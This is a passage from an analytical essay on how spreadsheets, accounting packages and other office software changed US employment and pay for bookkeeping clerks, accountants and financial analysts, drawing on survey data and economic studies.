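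Sampling error is trivial by comparison. The Bureau puts the relative standard error of the 2000 estimate at 0.6 percent, or about 10,000 clerks. The employer survey's estimate fell 13 percent from 2000 to May 2020, to 1,443,940 clerks. Over the same twenty years, the number of full-time clerks in the household survey fell 33 percent. The difference between these declines is too large for sampling error to explain.

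A change of categories can distort the figures for other clerks even more. Autor and Thompson contrast bookkeeping clerks with stock and inventory clerks, whose number rises in their data from 538,000 in 1980 to 1.48 million in 2018. In the monthly household survey, however, that occupation fell from 532,000 in 1983 to 459,000 in 1999. In 1988, the survey found 559,000 stock and inventory clerks, while the Bureau counted 2,152,000 jobs under the wider heading of "stock clerks and order fillers". The household survey later adopted the wider heading too, which added many people previously classified elsewhere. Autor and Thompson converted their data to consistent categories, but such a conversion is imprecise when one old category feeds several new ones, so some of the near-tripling is probably an artifact of the change.

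The same doubt applies less to their figure for bookkeeping clerks. The full-time series has used the same occupational title since 2000, so its 39 percent fall between 2000 and 2018 doesn't depend on a conversion. A fall of about 30 percent in the number of clerks since 1980 is therefore believable, though the 1980 starting point is uncertain.

### Whether accountants outgrew the workforce

In the household survey, the number of accountants rose by 50 percent between 1983 and 1999, during the first two decades of the spreadsheet, while total employment rose by 32 percent. By 1988, the number of accountants had already risen by 20 percent, compared with 14 percent for other workers.

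Employers' reports do not support the claim that easier calculation produced a boom in accountants between 1988 and 2000. Alpert and Auyer report that accountant jobs grew by 13.1 percent over those years while all jobs grew by 21.7 percent, so accountants' share of all jobs fell. For the 1980s, the household survey is the better guide only because there is no comparable count from employers.

In the household survey, the number of accountants grew by about 17 percent from 1999 to the late 2010s, almost exactly as fast as the workforce, so their share of workers stayed at roughly 1.2 percent. Soon after the pandemic, the survey showed 1.6 million accountants, or about 1 percent of workers, slightly below their share in 1983. The new occupation codes of 2020 may account for some of that drop. Even if the household survey is completely reliable, the accountants' share rose only in the 1980s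 and 1990s, and the rise was modest, at about one and a half extra accountants for every thousand workers.

The number of financial and management analysts grew much faster than the number of accountants, so analysts are stronger evidence that easier calculation created new jobs.

### How the popular numbers hold up

The claim that the number of accountants quadrupled is wrong. For it to have quadrupled to 1.94 million by the late 2010s, there would have to have been fewer than half a million accountants around 1980. The household survey found 1.1 million in 1983, little more than three years after VisiCalc went on sale.

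Planet Money's figure for clerks, a loss of 400,000, fits the data better. There is no census-based estimate for 2014 comparable to Autor and Thompson's for 2018, but we can make a rough one from the number of full-time clerks, which fell from 830,000 in 2014 to 679,000 in 2018. If the number of all clerks fell in proportion, there were about 1.36 million in 2014. That is 260,000 fewer than Autor and Thompson's figure for 1980 and 440,000 fewer than Hunt and Hunt's, so Planet Money's figure is within the range. The number of full-time clerks fell by another fifth between 2014 and 2019, so a loss of 400,000 was about right for the 35 years after VisiCalc but too small by the end of the decade.

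The 600,000 additional accountants are also plausible if the figure comes from the household survey, which shows a gain of 553,000 between 1983 and 1999 and about 835,000 by the late 2010s. Harford attributes the increase to number-crunching becoming cheaper and more powerful, which made people want more of it. But an economy with 50% more workers also has more firms to audit and more tax returns to prepare, even if calculation gets no cheaper.

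If accountants had kept their 1983 share of employment, there would have been about 1.7 million of them in 2018. Workforce growth therefore accounts for some 600,000 of the 835,000 accountants added between 1983 and 2018. That leaves only about 230,000 to be explained by easier calculation, new regulation, changed job titles and everything else. Adjusting for workforce growth also makes the clerks' losses far larger. If clerks had kept their 1980 share, there would have been 2.6 million of them in 2018, but there were 1.1 million. That shortfall of 1.5 million is nearly four times the number usually quoted, although the clerks' share would probably have kept falling without the spreadsheet.

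## How much of the change spreadsheets caused

Spreadsheets probably explain less than a fifth of the shortfall of 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks, though no study has measured their share. Several other changes in the same decades replaced more of the clerks' work than spreadsheets did.

In his radio story (WFAE, 2015), Goldstein names only spreadsheet software as the clerks' replacement. But the number of clerks fell fastest after 2000, so any explanation has to consider what else firms were buying by then.

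### Programs that kept the books

With an accounting package, someone at the paint wholesaler types each invoice once. The program debits receivables, credits sales, updates the hardware shop's balance and takes the paint out of inventory. It can also reject an entry whose debits and credits differ. People still have to compare the books with outside documents and chase late payers, but nobody has to copy entries from the journal to the ledger.

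The best-known package for small firms is QuickBooks, which Intuit launched in 1992 for owners with little or no accounting knowledge. *Business Software Adoption Through the Lens of Directed Technological Change* (Kim, Sutherland and Vetter, 2025) cites a 2005 estimate that it had three million customers and 74 percent of the retail market. The cheapest edition cost $99. One owner said it saved her ten hours a week, which could be a large part of a part-time bookkeeper's job.

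Kim and colleagues say that many private firms in the early 2000s still prepared their financial statements in spreadsheets or on paper, and they treat both methods as dependent on labor. So for some small firms, the spreadsheet was the old method that accounting packages replaced.

Large companies bought enterprise resource planning systems, which run purchasing, warehousing, sales and accounting from shared records. One of the most widely used was R/3, which the German company SAP released in 1992. When a warehouse worker records a shipment, the system automatically posts the cost of the goods to the ledger. Before these systems, the warehouse might have sent a slip to the accounting department, where a clerk entered the shipment again.

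*Decline in office and administrative support work* (2022), from the Conference Board, a business research group, attributes a 10.3 percent fall in financial clerk jobs between 2012–16 and 2017–21 to integrated sales and bookkeeping systems. That explanation is plausible, but the report gives no evidence for it beyond the fall itself. It does not compare firms with and without the systems, and the later period includes the pandemic.

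### Payroll, banking and offshoring

Payroll outsourcing is much older than the spreadsheet: Automatic Data Processing, now one of the largest payroll companies, began in 1949. A firm sends in its employees' hours, and the payroll company calculates the wages and taxes and pays the staff. Because one system handles thousands of firms, the work needs fewer people overall. But employers report payroll clerks separately from bookkeeping clerks, so outsourcing lowers the number of bookkeeping clerks only where a general bookkeeper used to do the payroll.

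Electronic banking reduced the work of paying bills and checking bank statements. American banks began building a network for direct deposits and other electronic transfers in the 1970s, but businesses and households kept writing more checks each year until the 1990s. As check use fell, clerks had fewer checks to write, deposit and trace. By the mid-2000s, many accounting programs also connected to banks and credit card companies, so firms could import transactions without retyping them.

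Offshoring eliminates American jobs by moving the work abroad. It became practical for routine bookkeeping when companies could send documents abroad cheaply, and General Electric opened a large back office in India in 1997. Offshoring may explain some job losses at big companies after that, but Kim and colleagues expect that the small private firms in their data hardly ever used it in the early 2000s.

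The 2001 recession also makes the timing harder to interpret. The number of full-time clerks fell most steeply between 2001 and 2003, and other research has found evidence that routine jobs disappear faster in recessions. A firm might own an accounting package for years and cut the clerk's job only when sales fell. The software and the recession would then both be causes, and there would be no sensible way to work out how much of the job loss was due to each.

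### Where the extra accountants came from

Economic growth explains most of the rise in the number of accountants. It leaves about 230,000 accountants unexplained by 2018, so all other causes together could have added at most that many on balance.

One commonly suggested cause is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. It requires the managers and auditors of public companies to report on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep accounts accurate. Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending from mid-November 2004.

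The law created a lot of work. Kim and colleagues cite a study that found audit fees rose by more than 80 percent at companies subject to the control reports, and by more than 40 percent at smaller public companies that were not. A California accounting firm offered its employees $20,000 for referring an experienced accountant it then hired.

But the law came too late to explain most of the extra accountants. By 1999, the household survey already showed about 195,000 more accountants than the 1983 share would imply, and their share hardly changed between then and 2018. Either the law added little demand relative to the size of the occupation, or something else reduced demand at about the same time.

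Accounting software may have done so. Kim and colleagues searched the résumés of 33 million people who had worked at private firms for signs that a firm had started using it, such as a mention of installing QuickBooks. They compared states from 1999 to 2008. Some states had few accountants for each public company, so the law should have caused a worse shortage there. After 2004, hourly pay for accountants rose $1.11 more in the third of states with the worst expected shortage than in the third with the mildest. The number of firms adopting accounting software also rose about 9 percent more, although that estimate is only marginally significant. Adoption of antivirus software showed no such difference, so the result probably doesn't reflect a general enthusiasm for computers.

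The number of accountants per private firm also fell more in the shortage states. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that software displaced accountants, but it could have happened without any software, because public companies and large audit firms were hiring accountants away from private firms. Their evidence is much stronger that shortages lead firms to buy software than on what the software then did to jobs. A simple comparison of firms with and without software can also mislead, since some firms bought it because they could not find staff.

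Tax complexity is harder to assess. Congress rewrote the federal income tax in 1986 and has amended it many times since, and each change gives accountants something to explain to clients. Tax software reduces demand for accountants by completing simple returns with little or no help. There is no good estimate of the net effect on the number of accountants.

### Office software and local employment

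*Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022) is the most ambitious attempt to measure what office software did to clerical jobs. It counts how many software products employers named in online job ads for office support workers, a group that includes secretaries, bookkeeping clerks, receptionists and bank tellers. The ads are from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. The average ad for a bookkeeping clerk named 0.69 products in 2007 and 1.65 in 2016, the largest increase among the ten biggest office support occupations.

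The two economists wanted to know whether places that adopted more software lost more of these jobs. A direct comparison would be unreliable because places differ in other ways. For example, firms in expensive cities invest more in information technology per clerical worker, according to the Cleveland Fed (2025). High wages there could lead firms both to buy software and to employ fewer clerks.

Dillender and Forsythe therefore predicted each area's software use from its older mix of industries. Suppose 70 percent of one town's office workers are bookkeeping clerks and 30 percent are bank tellers, and another town has the reverse. Nationally, the number of software products per job ad rose by 0.96 for bookkeeping clerks and 0.25 for tellers. The predicted rise is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75 in the first town and 0.46 in the second. The real calculation covers every office support occupation,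 leaves the area's own ads out of the national figure, and uses the area's industries in 2000 or 1970. If the first town then loses more office jobs than the second, local circumstances in 2010 are less likely to be the reason.

They measured software use in standard deviations, a unit based on how much areas differed in 2007. An increase of one standard deviation lowered office support's share of local employment by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 13 percent. The table shows the effect on office support workers as a percentage of the working-age population, using several versions of the method:

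| Version | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, industries in 2000 | −0.58 | 0.14 |
| Main estimate, industries in 1970 | −0.46 | 0.12 |
| Without areas of over 1 million people | −1.06 | 0.32 |
| Microsoft Office and similar software only | −2.21 | 0.99 |
| Changes over four to five years, industries in 2000 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Changes over four to five years, industries in 1970 | −0.17 | 0.20 |

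The last two rows are the most worrying. When Dillender and Forsythe compared changes over 2007–2012 and 2012–2016 instead of using each year's data, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They describe these results as similar but less precise, which seems generous, because the estimates shrank by more than half in one case and by more than four-fifths in the other. A real effect of software on jobs ought to show up over four or five years at least as clearly as from one year to the next.

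The Microsoft Office row comes closest to a test of spreadsheets, but it combines Excel with word processing and other programs. Dillender and Forsythe also warn that the estimate may be biased because predicted software use is only weakly related to actual use.

Bookkeeping clerks made up only about 7 percent of office support workers in 2016, so even a reliable average for the group might not apply to them. The study also begins 28 years after VisiCalc went on sale, so it may show what happened when offices that already had spreadsheets adopted more software, rather than what the first spreadsheets did.

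The ads are more informative about tasks. For each additional software product an ad listed, it had 8.5 percent more mentions of routine accounting tasks and 31 percent more mentions of higher-level accounting and finance tasks. In a University of Illinois press release, Forsythe describes an office where one or two people now do the work of a roomful of secretaries, use Excel and QuickBooks, and do some accounting as well. If that office is typical, software moved some accounting work to office staff, whereas in the popular story work moved from clerks to accountants. The two programs' effects would also be hard to separate, because the same person uses both.

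### Software spending and accounting graduates

In *Technological Investment and Accounting*, Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter (2024) matched each industry's software spending from 2009 to 2019 with census data on how many accounting, finance and other business graduates worked there and what they earned. In effect, they asked whether accounting graduates gained less than other business graduates when an industry spent more on software.

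Spending on ready-made software typically grew by 11 percent a year. Growth of that size was associated with 0.8 percent more jobs for accounting graduates, 1.8 percent more for other business graduates and 2.4 percent more for finance graduates. So accounting graduates did not lose jobs as software spending grew, but they fell behind the other two groups.

Slow job growth could also mean that too few people wanted to be accountants. Friedman and colleagues tested this by looking at pay, which should rise if accountants are scarce and be held down if demand for them is weak. As software spending rose, finance graduates' pay rose while accounting graduates' pay stayed flat or fell slightly. The gap remained when the researchers compared graduates within the same industry and year, so it is unlikely that accounting graduates simply worked in weaker industries.

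This is good evidence that software favored finance graduates over accounting graduates, but it isn't proof. An industry moving into more complex financial work might need both more software and more finance graduates. The study also classifies people by their degree, so it includes accounting graduates who became chief executives but leaves out bookkeeping clerks without degrees.

The results also don't point to spreadsheets in particular. UCLA Anderson Review suggests QuickBooks and the tax program TurboTax as possible explanations. Friedman and colleagues found much the same pattern for ready-made software, custom software and programs that firms wrote for themselves. Spreadsheet programs count only as ready-made software, so they can hardly be the main reason for a pattern that appears in all three categories.

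### What it would take to isolate the spreadsheet

No published study appears to isolate the effect of spreadsheets, or even of personal computers, on the number of bookkeeping clerks or accountants. The closest is *New Technologies and the Labor Market* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2018), which counted mentions of 48 technologies in 4.2 million job ads from three Boston and New York newspapers between 1960 and 2000. It listed Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel separately, and compared the mentions of each technology with the tasks in the same ads.

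Job ads that named most of the technologies had more mentions of analytic tasks, such as researching and planning, but ads that named office software generally did not. Ads that named Excel had more words about dealing with people, such as negotiating and coordinating. Atalay and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate what would have happened without certain technologies, and concluded that Microsoft Office slightly reduced income inequality. That estimate covers Word and PowerPoint as well as Excel, so it is limited evidence against the view that spreadsheets mainly helped highly educated analysts at the expense of clerks.

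Their data could support a study of bookkeeping ads, though not a decisive one. The list of 48 technologies includes no accounting package, so a fall in bookkeeping ads as Lotus spread might have been caused by accounting programs on the same computers. Only about one ad in 900 mentioned Lotus, and many employers probably didn't bother to name it.

A convincing study would need records from individual firms in the 1980s and 1990s, showing when each firm bought a spreadsheet, an accounting package and a payroll service, and how many hours its clerks worked before and after. Some firms would also have to have adopted spreadsheets earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their need for clerks. VisiCalc's release might provide such a difference, though few firms had a suitable computer in 1979 and those that did were not typical. It ran on the Apple II before it ran on Tandy's computers,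 so a firm that happened to own a Tandy had to wait.

Modern job-ad data is detailed but starts too late to show how spreadsheets changed bookkeeping and accounting jobs. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus*, identified tasks, tools and technologies in more than 155 million online job ads. Their monthly data starts in 2015, when nearly all offices already used spreadsheets.

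### How large the effect could be

Without such a study, the best available check is to estimate how much of a clerk's week a spreadsheet could have saved. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Lotus 1-2-3 let certified public accountants throw away their columnar pads. The saving for clerks depends on how much of their own work they did on such pads.

Suppose a spreadsheet cuts the time for columnar work by 90 percent, clerks work forty hours a week, and the amount of work stays the same. At their 1980 share of employment, there would have been 2.6 million clerks in 2018. The table shows how many of those jobs the spreadsheet would have made unnecessary:

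| Hours of columnar work per week | Clerk jobs saved | Share of the 1.5 million shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 120,000 | 8% |
| 4 | about 230,000 | 16% |
| 13 | about 760,000 | 51% |

Nobody recorded how many hours clerks spent on columnar work. Two to four hours a week seems reasonable for a job that was mainly recording and checking transactions, and the estimate of less than a fifth is based on that range. Thirteen hours, about a third of the week, is hard to believe for the average clerk.

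The true figure could be higher if spreadsheets let accountants and managers take over other work from clerks, or if many small firms kept their books in a spreadsheet. It could be lower, or even negative, if managers who could run many more projections asked clerks for more data. To attribute most of the decline to spreadsheets, one would need to show that such indirect effects were much larger than the direct time savings.

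Spreadsheets could have added up to 230,000 accountant jobs, the number that economic growth doesn't explain. They may have added none, since employers' reports show no boom in accountants between 1988 and 2000.

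## Why cheaper calculation created more analysis

Since the early 1980s, the number of Americans who use financial figures to plan or advise has grown much faster than the workforce. Faster calculation probably contributed, because managers who could get an answer in minutes asked more questions. But it added jobs only if the number of analyses rose faster than the time spent on each one fell, and no one seems to have estimated whether that happened.

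### How fast analyst jobs grew

The best period for a comparison is 1983 to 2002, when the household survey's categories hardly changed. The table gives figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in thousands of people:

| Occupation | 1983 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial managers | 357 | 803 | +125% |
| Securities and financial services sales | 212 | 568 | +168% |
| Management-related jobs other than accounting | 1,861 | 3,480 | +87% |
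| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,970 | 1,592 | −19% |
| All employed people | 100,834 | 136,485 | +35% |

The management-related group is a mixture. It contains management analysts and various financial officers, but also personnel specialists, buyers and building inspectors.

If financial managers had kept their 1983 share of employment, there would have been about 483,000 of them in 2002. The household survey counted 320,000 more. Employers' reports show a much smaller increase of no more than 12 percent between 1988 and about 2000, while all jobs grew by 22 percent. Much of the household survey's increase after 1988 may therefore be people whose employers already classed them as financial managers.

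The case for real growth is stronger for management analysts, who advise organizations on how to run better, often as outside consultants. The household survey found 126,000 of them in 1984. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 756,000 worked full time for an employer in 2024, and 694,000 in 2025. Even though the recent figures leave out the self-employed, the number has risen more than fivefold, while total employment rose by 56 percent. A message-board post, *Spreadsheets and AI*, appears to copy a recent official table that puts the full number at 1.08 million. Relabeling is unlikely to explain most of an increase that large.

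Much of the growth came late, though. Deming, Ong and Summers calculate in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) that business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022. They find that recent growth in business and management jobs was concentrated among management analysts, managers of scientists and engineers, and miscellaneous business specialists. By 2012 nearly every office had owned a spreadsheet program for twenty years, so the spreadsheet's arrival can hardly explain that part of the growth.

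### New titles and old work

In 1983 the household survey had no separate category for financial analysts or budget analysts, so nobody can use it to trace either job back to that year. IPUMS's *Occupation Codes* lists financial managers, management analysts and "other financial officers" among the categories for 1983 to 1991. Unionstats' *Occupation Classification* has the same codes for the years up to 2002. Coders probably put most financial and budget analysts under "other financial officers".

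The later official list, *13-0000 Business and Financial Operations Occupations*, has separate entries for budget analysts, credit analysts, financial analysts and personal financial advisors. The table in the message-board post lists 422,000 financial and investment analysts, 67,000 budget analysts and 576,000 personal financial advisors. Only the categories are new, so these figures don't mean that a million jobs appeared after the spreadsheet.

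This work predates the electronic spreadsheet. In Levy's essay for Pocket, Harvard business students of the 1970s regard making spreadsheets as a chore for accountants, secretaries and "junior analysts", so some analysts were already filling in columnar paper. Harford goes too far when he tells the BBC's audience that high-finance jobs that depend on trying out different numbers "barely existed" before the software. There may have been few such jobs, but we can't confirm that from the survey categories of the time.

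Reclassification also moved people into analyst and management jobs on paper. The new system that the survey adopted in January 2003 created "a complete break in comparability", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99*. The bureau's conversion table shows that the new system put 5 percent of the old administrative support group, or about 930,000 people, under management, business and financial operations, although they had not changed jobs. Brown University similarly warns that the new codes in the 2000 census, on balance, counted more occupations as managerial or professional.

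The data also have a break in 1983, when the survey's occupational categories changed. About a quarter of the people whom the old system would have called economists went into other categories, half of them to management analysts and half to accountants (Mellor 1985). Since the survey found 98,000 economists in 1983, the change added roughly 16,000 management analysts, about one in eight of the number counted in 1984. In a comparison that starts in the 1970s, these reclassified workers would wrongly appear as growth.

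Deming and colleagues think some of the growth in managers and business analysts may be title inflation, which can happen even under fixed categories, as when a firm calls a supervisor a manager. They still see a real shift from routine monitoring toward strategy and decisions. That seems a fair reading of the figures for management analysts but a more doubtful one for financial managers.

### Asking for another scenario

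Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant in the 1970s, became the first registered owner of VisiCalc. He told Goldstein that changing one number in a paper plan could take a day. With VisiCalc he could play what he called "the what-if game", and according to Goldstein, people began asking accountants like Sneider to do more. They wanted to know what would happen if they hired more employees, charged a little less or borrowed more money.

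Some of the new demand came from people who would never have paid an accountant for a projection. Goldstein mentions doctors who used spreadsheets for anesthesia calculations and a casino that used one to decide where to put its slot machines. Other people did not use spreadsheets to calculate at all. Bricklin's mother, a middle school principal, kept track of students in one for a couple of years before noticing that it could add.

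Sneider can speak reliably about how his own work changed, but his experience is weaker evidence about accountants in general, because the first buyer of a program probably has more use for it than most of his colleagues.

His story also doesn't show whether the extra requests filled the time he had saved. Suppose that each new scenario for the paint wholesaler's budget, done on paper, takes an accountant a day and costs $100. The manager thinks the first scenario is worth $400, the second $150, the third $70, the fourth $40, the fifth $25 and the sixth $15, and so orders two. If a spreadsheet cuts the cost to $20, the manager orders five. The manager gets two and a half times as much analysis and is better off, but the accountant works for one day instead of two. The manager would have to order ten scenarios to keep the accountant as busy as before.

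A firm may also get more analysis without hiring an analyst. A manager who can use a spreadsheet may run the fifth scenario personally, as the finance chief at Connecticut Mutual did over a weekend.

### When more analyses mean more hours

The general rule depends on the elasticity of demand, *E*, meaning how strongly orders for analysis respond to its price. Suppose calculation takes four-fifths of the time for an analysis, the spreadsheet makes it practically instant, and the price falls in proportion to the hours. Hours and price per analysis then both fall to 20 percent of their old levels.

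With a constant elasticity, the number of analyses rises to 0.2^(−*E*) times the old number. Each takes 0.2 times as long, so total hours become

0.2 × 0.2^(−*E*) = 0.2^(1−*E*)

times the old level. Some results:

| Elasticity | Number of analyses (old level = 1) | Total hours (old level = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 |

Demand for analysis rises in every row, so we can infer little about jobs from the growth in demand after 1979. As with the billing machine's invoices, hours rise only when the elasticity is above 1, and in the wholesaler's case it is about 0.6.

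The assumption that the price falls in proportion to the hours matters a great deal. Levy's accountant who held back a finished rush job was keeping the saving for himself. If the hours per analysis fall to 20 percent of their old level but the price falls only to 60 percent, an elasticity of 1.5 gives 2.2 times as many analyses and 0.43 times the total hours. Work shrinks by more than half even though demand is elastic. Competition should eventually push the price down, but that can take years.

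Many analyses have no price because a manager asks a salaried colleague to do them. In these cases, spreadsheets reduce the wait and the embarrassment of asking someone to spend another day reworking figures by hand. The same reasoning applies, but the elasticity is very hard to measure.

Employment figures can be used to estimate the elasticity of demand for analysis, but the result depends on the survey. In the household survey, financial managers' share of employment rose by two-thirds between 1983 and 2002. If their hours per analysis fell to 20 percent of their earlier level and nothing else changed, the elasticity would have been about 1.3. In employers' reports, financial managers' share fell between 1988 and 2000, which implies an elasticity below 1. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the method attributes every change in financial management to cheaper calculation.

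### Cotton, steel and cars

Elasticity is unlikely to stay constant over a long period. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, argues that it often falls as a product gets cheaper, and that this is why automation adds jobs in some periods and removes them in others. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) uses two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. In a summary for a general audience, Bessen writes that jobs in cotton textiles and steel grew rapidly alongside automation for a century or more before falling sharply.

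His explanation is that demand is eventually satisfied. When cloth is expensive, most people own few clothes and would like more, so a lower price raises sales enough that the mills hire more workers. Once wardrobes are full, another price cut sells little extra cloth. The mills still need fewer workers per yard, so employment falls.

The formula gives the same pattern. If hours per analysis fall to 20 percent of their original level when the elasticity is 1.5, total hours rise to 2.2 times their original level. Later, a better program cuts the remaining time per analysis to 20 percent again, but by then managers have most of the analysis they want and the elasticity is 0.5. Total hours fall back to where they started, with 25 times as many analyses. Someone who looked at only one of these periods could conclude that automation creates jobs for analysts or that it eliminates them, depending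 on the period.

Rising employment alone would not prove that demand was elastic, because a growing economy buys more cloth at any price. The later job losses are better evidence, since they happened while the economy kept growing. Foreign competition could also explain the losses, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen cites research that attributes most of the decline in manufacturing since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

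Farming's share of employment fell over a much longer period, even though output rose. Deming and colleagues report that farming employed more than 40 percent of American workers in 1880 and about 3 percent in 1970, and they attribute the decline to the limited amount of food that people want.

Financial analysis is harder to place on this path, because statisticians can count yards of cloth but have no series for the number of budget scenarios or what each one cost. A manager can read only so many versions of a budget before having to decide, which suggests that demand must level off for any one question. But new questions can keep total demand growing, and the share of workers in business occupations was still rising in 2022. Bessen expects current technologies to shrink some industries and expand others, so his history does not settle whether demand for analysts will grow or shrink.

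### Other reasons for finance to grow

Finance would have expanded in the 1980s without VisiCalc. Regulators ended fixed commissions on share trades in 1975, and a 1980 law began to phase out limits on the interest that banks could pay depositors. Banks and brokers then had more prices to set and more products to sell. The number of people selling securities and financial services rose by 168 percent between 1983 and 2002, faster than the number of financial managers. A spreadsheet saves a salesperson relatively little time, so something else must have driven most of that growth, and the same cause probably raised demand for financial managers too.

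Buyouts are harder to separate from spreadsheets. In a leveraged buyout, investors purchase a company mostly with borrowed money and repay the debt from the company's earnings. Before they bid, they need to know whether earnings would still cover the interest if revenue fell by 10 percent or a planned factory sale fell through. Kohlberg Kravis Roberts, the best-known buyout firm, opened in 1976, before VisiCalc, so spreadsheets did not start the business. But Goldstein describes how Wall Street became obsessed with using spreadsheets to test mergers and deal structures, and getting answers so easily may well have encouraged more bids. Analysts hired for these deals owed their jobs partly to the buyout boom and partly to the spreadsheet.

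Deming offers a broader explanation in *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay in his newsletter Forked Lightning. Businesses once lacked information, so they employed large numbers of people to record and file it. Financial clerks, secretaries and other back-office workers fell from 12.7 percent of the workforce in 1980 to 6.8 percent in 2022. Once computers had made records abundant, he argues, the ability to make sense of them became more valuable. This would raise demand for analysts even if no one asked for a second scenario, and much of the increase would be due to the accounting packages and company-wide systems that produced the records.

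Friedman and colleagues found a link between software spending and jobs for finance graduates, which is the best evidence that software raised demand for financial analysis outside banking. Banking laws and buyouts don't easily explain this link, but it is better evidence that software in general raises demand for analysis than for any claim about VisiCalc or Lotus.

### Whether the extra analysis was useful

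Employment figures don't show how much of the added analysis was valuable and how much was busywork. A manager who asks a subordinate for a tenth version of the budget usually doesn't pay for it, and so may ask for versions that aren't worth the staff time they take. Frankston was already complaining in 1984 about the pressure to run the numbers.

If the new analysis had greatly improved business decisions, one might expect output per worker to have grown faster. Deming and colleagues describe productivity growth over the last several decades as relatively slow, and recall the economist Robert Solow's 1987 joke that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Slow growth is only weak evidence that the analysis didn't help much, because analysts were a small part of the workforce.

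Competition can also create work that benefits nobody overall. Suppose two investors are bidding for the same company. One gains an advantage by hiring an analyst for $50,000. If the other does the same, the odds are roughly even again, but they have spent $100,000 between them. Some of the money may be well spent, because a careful bidder is less likely to overpay for a bad company. The household survey counts two more analysts whether or not the money was well spent.

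## What happened to pay and to the clerks themselves

After inflation, bookkeeping clerks earned about 39 percent more per hour in 2018 than in 1980, although there were almost a third fewer of them. That doesn't mean automation was good for the people who were clerks in 1980, because the 2018 average leaves out everyone who had left the job. The average may also have risen partly because lower-paid clerks left. No one seems to have tracked individual American clerks, so the best evidence on what happened to them comes from a Swedish study of declining occupations in general.

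### Routine tasks and routine jobs

The standard account of how computers affect jobs is *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). It defines a routine task as one a machine can do by following explicit rules. Posting a sale to the ledger is routine because a programmer can specify what to do in every case. Reading a scrawled check was not routine in 2003, because people could do it but couldn't explain how.

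Autor and colleagues argue that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine ones, such as solving problems and persuading customers. They say computers had taken over calculating from bookkeepers and other workers. They see this as a reversal, because earlier office technology had increased the demand for clerks.

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" combined official descriptions of job tasks with census and household survey data from 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s. The shift away from it, which had been small in the 1960s, was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. Almost half of the estimated effect on demand for college graduates came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

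In their model, computers and people are perfect substitutes in routine tasks, so the pay for a given amount of routine work falls with the price of computing. Employment in routine jobs shrank across the industrialized countries, but Autor and Thompson cite a series of studies in which pay did not consistently fall with it. This may be partly because pay in the model is for a task, while an employer pays for a whole job. A bookkeeping clerk, for example, posts entries but also finds out why a customer disputes a bill.

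### How pay can rise in a shrinking job

Autor and Thompson treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that a worker must be able to do every task in it that machines don't. They also assume that all tasks lie on a single scale of expertise, so anyone who can do a hard task can do all the easier ones. At the bottom are generic tasks, such as carrying boxes, which any adult can do and which machines never take over in the model.

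Suppose the expertise scale runs from 0 to 1 and workers are spread evenly along it. The paint wholesaler's inventory clerk counts cans, a generic task, and works out prices, which requires expertise of 0.3, so 70 percent of workers qualify. The bookkeeping clerk copies entries, which requires 0.2, and sorts out disputed accounts, which requires 0.6, so only 40 percent qualify.

Software now takes over every task between 0 and 0.4. Only the counting is left for the inventory clerk, so anyone can do the job, and newcomers push its pay down to what other unskilled jobs offer. The newcomers can't compete for the bookkeeping job because they can't sort out disputed accounts. The bookkeeping clerk no longer spends half the day copying entries and gets more done, so the pay for that job goes up.

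The model is less successful at explaining why half a million clerks' jobs disappeared. In the example, 40 percent of workers qualify as bookkeeping clerks both before and after the software arrives, because the hardest task in the job has not changed. In the formal model, employment in such a job stays constant and falls only relative to jobs that have become easy to enter, so something else must explain the loss. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that automating the easiest task narrows the pool of people who do the job. That would follow only if the job also gained harder tasks, which the formal model leaves out.

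### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test these ideas, Autor and Thompson compared the government's 1977 and 2018 task lists for 303 occupations to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. The two lists often describe the same task in different words, so Autor and Thompson used software from OpenAI that turns each description into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close neighbor in the same occupation's 2018 list, and a 2018 task as added if it had none in the 1977 list.

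They then scored each task by how rare its words are. Their reasoning is that officials who write for job seekers use a specialist's word only when they can't easily avoid it. The score uses a standard index of word frequency,

10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4),

where *U* is how often a word occurs, adjusted for how many different subjects it occurs in. The index is 61 for "color" and 30.5 for "luminance", which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100, so that rarer words score higher, and average the scores over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation.

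The method is crude. It treats "mop" as an expert's term because the word is rare in print, and it gives testing the physical properties of materials a low score because those words are common. Autor and Thompson correct some of these mistakes with a list of words that fourth graders know. The results can also be delicate. Losing simple tasks such as punching cards raised file clerks' expertise by 0.23 standard deviations, but gaining tasks such as typing file numbers into a computer lowered it by 0.28.

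Still, the scores predict changes in pay. When the expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 percent. When it rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, the number of jobs fell by about 5 percent. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations with 10 percent more tasks had about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more jobs.

These averages don't predict well what will happen to a single occupation. On its own, the change in expertise explains about 4 percent of the differences among occupations in pay growth and about 2 percent in employment growth.

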